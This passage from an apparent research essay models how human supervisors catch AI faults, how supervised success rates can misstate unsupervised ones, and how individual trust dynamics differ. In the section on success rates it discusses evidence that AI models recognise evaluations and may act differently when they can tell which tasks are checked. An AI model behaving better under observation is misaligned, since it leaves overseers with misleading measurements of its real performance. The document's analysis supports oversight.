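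These results suggest that k depends on the fault as well as on the supervisor. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly say in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that catching an AI's errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work, three factors that a single k combines.

It is harder to show that supervisors become less effective over time. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code in public software projects. The reviewers' approval rate rose from 30.5% in the first half of their reviews to 36.6% in the second, while four measures of how varied, specific and useful their comments were showed no clear decline. Complacency could explain the rise, but so could better code or reviewers who had learned what to look for. Anthropic's experiment, in which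 testers blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, is clearer evidence because the commands were known to be dangerous.

Weaker supervision can also hide a fall in competence. Suppose an agent has a competence of 0.95 and a reviewer catches 80% of its faults. The reviewer finds 4 faults in 100 changes, so the recorded success rate is 96%. If competence then falls to 0.80 and the reviewer, now complacent, catches only 20% of faults, they again find 4 in 100. The recorded success rate is still 96%, but the number of missed faults per 100 changes has risen from 1 to 16.

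Making k depend on trust, the type of fault and how long the person has been working can repair the formalism. Trust and supervision then have to be worked out together, because each affects the other. Measuring k is harder. A company could plant known faults and count how many its reviewers find, but Bainbridge warned that operators will stop trusting a system if someone artificially raises its failure rate. So the reviewers would need to know that some faults are planted, which might make them more alert than usual.

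The measure of trust as forgone supervision needs a larger change. It counts the hours a person spends checking, so an alert reviewer and a bored one who spend the same time get the same value for m. Counting the faults each would be expected to catch would distinguish them, but it would give up the measure's main advantage, which is that hours are easy to count.

### Success rates with and without a supervisor

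A record of supervised work is a good guide to unsupervised work only if the machine succeeds equally often in both. Let p₁ be its success rate when supervised and p₂ its success rate when not. The record predicts an average loss of (1 − p₁)L for each unsupervised task, but the true loss is (1 − p₂)L. The record therefore understates the loss by

(p₁ − p₂)L

In the earlier example, a check costs $2 and catches 80% of faults, and a missed fault costs $50. If p₁ is 0.97, a check seems to save only $1.20, so the programmer stops checking and expects to lose $1.50 per task. But if p₂ is 0.90, the average loss is $5.00. Supervising the task would have cost $2.30, made up of $2 for the check and an expected 30 cents for missed faults. Most of the value of supervision here comes from its effect on the machine's performance, which a model with a fixed p leaves out.

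Such a gap can have ordinary causes. A supervisor may answer an agent's questions or correct a misunderstanding halfway through. People may also test a machine in one setting and use it in another. Kirgis and colleagues had another AI model play the user in conversations with ChatGPT-4o, starting from the same 14 prompts on the public chat site and through the programmers' interface. Harmful behaviour was nearly twice as intense through the programmers' interface, and ChatGPT-4o suggested outside help 40 times as often on the chat site. OpenAI's documentation had presented the programmers' version as a way to evaluate the chat model.

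A machine might also respond to signs that someone is testing it. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports evidence that AI models often recognise when they may be under evaluation. This does not prove that models behave differently when tested, but it weakens the usual reason for assuming that p₁ and p₂ are equal.

Even ten thousand supervised runs would give a precise estimate of p₁ but no direct information about p₂. A better method is to let the machine work alone and check a random sample of its results afterwards. If 300 sampled results contain no faults, the programmer can be 95% confident that the unsupervised failure rate is below about 1%, provided the checks would have found any faults. The sampled tasks must also be indistinguishable from the others while the machine is working.

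If the machine can tell which tasks people will check, those checks can't measure p₂, even though it still exists. The programmer would have to rely on faults found during use. This is a particular problem for Loi and colleagues' measure of trust, because its integral starts from the chance of success without supervision. A person can still state a belief about that chance, but a supervised record gives them little evidence for it.

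People, too, can act differently when someone is watching. Bainbridge mentions an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. Anyone who estimated the operators' trust from their use of the automation while managers were present would have overestimated it.

### People whom the average does not describe

A trust model fitted to pooled data may not describe any individual well. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024) reports an experiment in which 130 people worked with a threat detector that was right 62% to 70% of the time and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Chung and Yang fitted the Beta model of trust to each person separately and found the same three types as Guo and Yang, namely Bayesian decision makers, disbelievers and oscillators.

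The table gives the average weights that each group's fitted models assign to a success and a failure. The last column, calculated from these averages, gives the level that trust would eventually approach if the detector were right 70% of the time.

| Group | People | Weight of a success | Weight of a failure | Resting level of trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision makers | 91 | 2.21 | 1.88 | 0.73 |
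| Disbelievers | 25 | 0.43 | 6.48 | 0.13 |
| Oscillators | 14 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Everyone | 130 | 1.64 | 2.57 | 0.60 |

The last row shows that, on average, failures affect trust more than successes do. In the largest group, with 70% of the participants, successes count slightly more, but the 25 disbelievers are enough to reverse the average. Earlier findings that people give failures more weight may also partly reflect such a minority, although the detectors in those experiments were more reliable.

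Suppose a controller used the average parameters and aimed for a trust of 0.70. It would estimate that everyone's trust settles at 0.60 and try to raise it. Most people would already be slightly above the target, so the controller would push them further towards over-trust. It would have little effect on the disbelievers. With that group's average parameters, a hundred successes in a row would raise trust only from 0.18 to 0.26.

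Disbelievers also cross-checked the detector more often, on 78% of trials compared with 51% for Bayesian decision makers. While checking, participants couldn't see their other task, keeping a drifting circle on target. Disbelievers scored about 133 points less on that task and only 14 more on detecting threats, a difference that was not statistically significant. By the outcome standard, they supervised too much, which the average cross-checking rate would not have revealed.

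An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. In Yu and colleagues' data, the overall approval rate rose by 6.1 percentage points, but it fell for 28% of reviewers. A warning about complacency sent to everyone would have reached many people who were already becoming stricter.

Identifying a person's type before they start work would be useful. Chung and Yang compared the groups on 28 personal characteristics and found significant differences in seven, including that disbelievers expected less benefit from the technology. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, also found three types and low expectations among disbelievers, which makes the difference in expectations more credible than the other six.

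Chung and Yang then used the seven characteristics to predict each person's type, with 70% accuracy. Guessing "Bayesian decision maker" for everyone in the full sample would also have been right 70% of the time. Unlike that guess, the prediction identified some people in the smaller groups, but a few early trust ratings might be more useful than a personality questionnaire.

Estimating separate parameters for each person, with the group's data as a starting point, would fix the problem for most people. Guo and Yang's model already does this. A controller could then detect that a disbeliever's trust hardly responds to further successes, and stop using them to raise it.

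It is less clear what a model should estimate for the oscillators. Even with separate parameters for each person, the model's typical error was 0.243 for them, compared with 0.057 for the Bayesian decision makers. Chung and Yang defined the groups partly by this error, so the oscillators may be several kinds of people whom the model fits badly. Their trust may depend on something other than the detector's record, or their ratings may not reflect a stable attitude at all, in which case a controller would have no trust state to steer.
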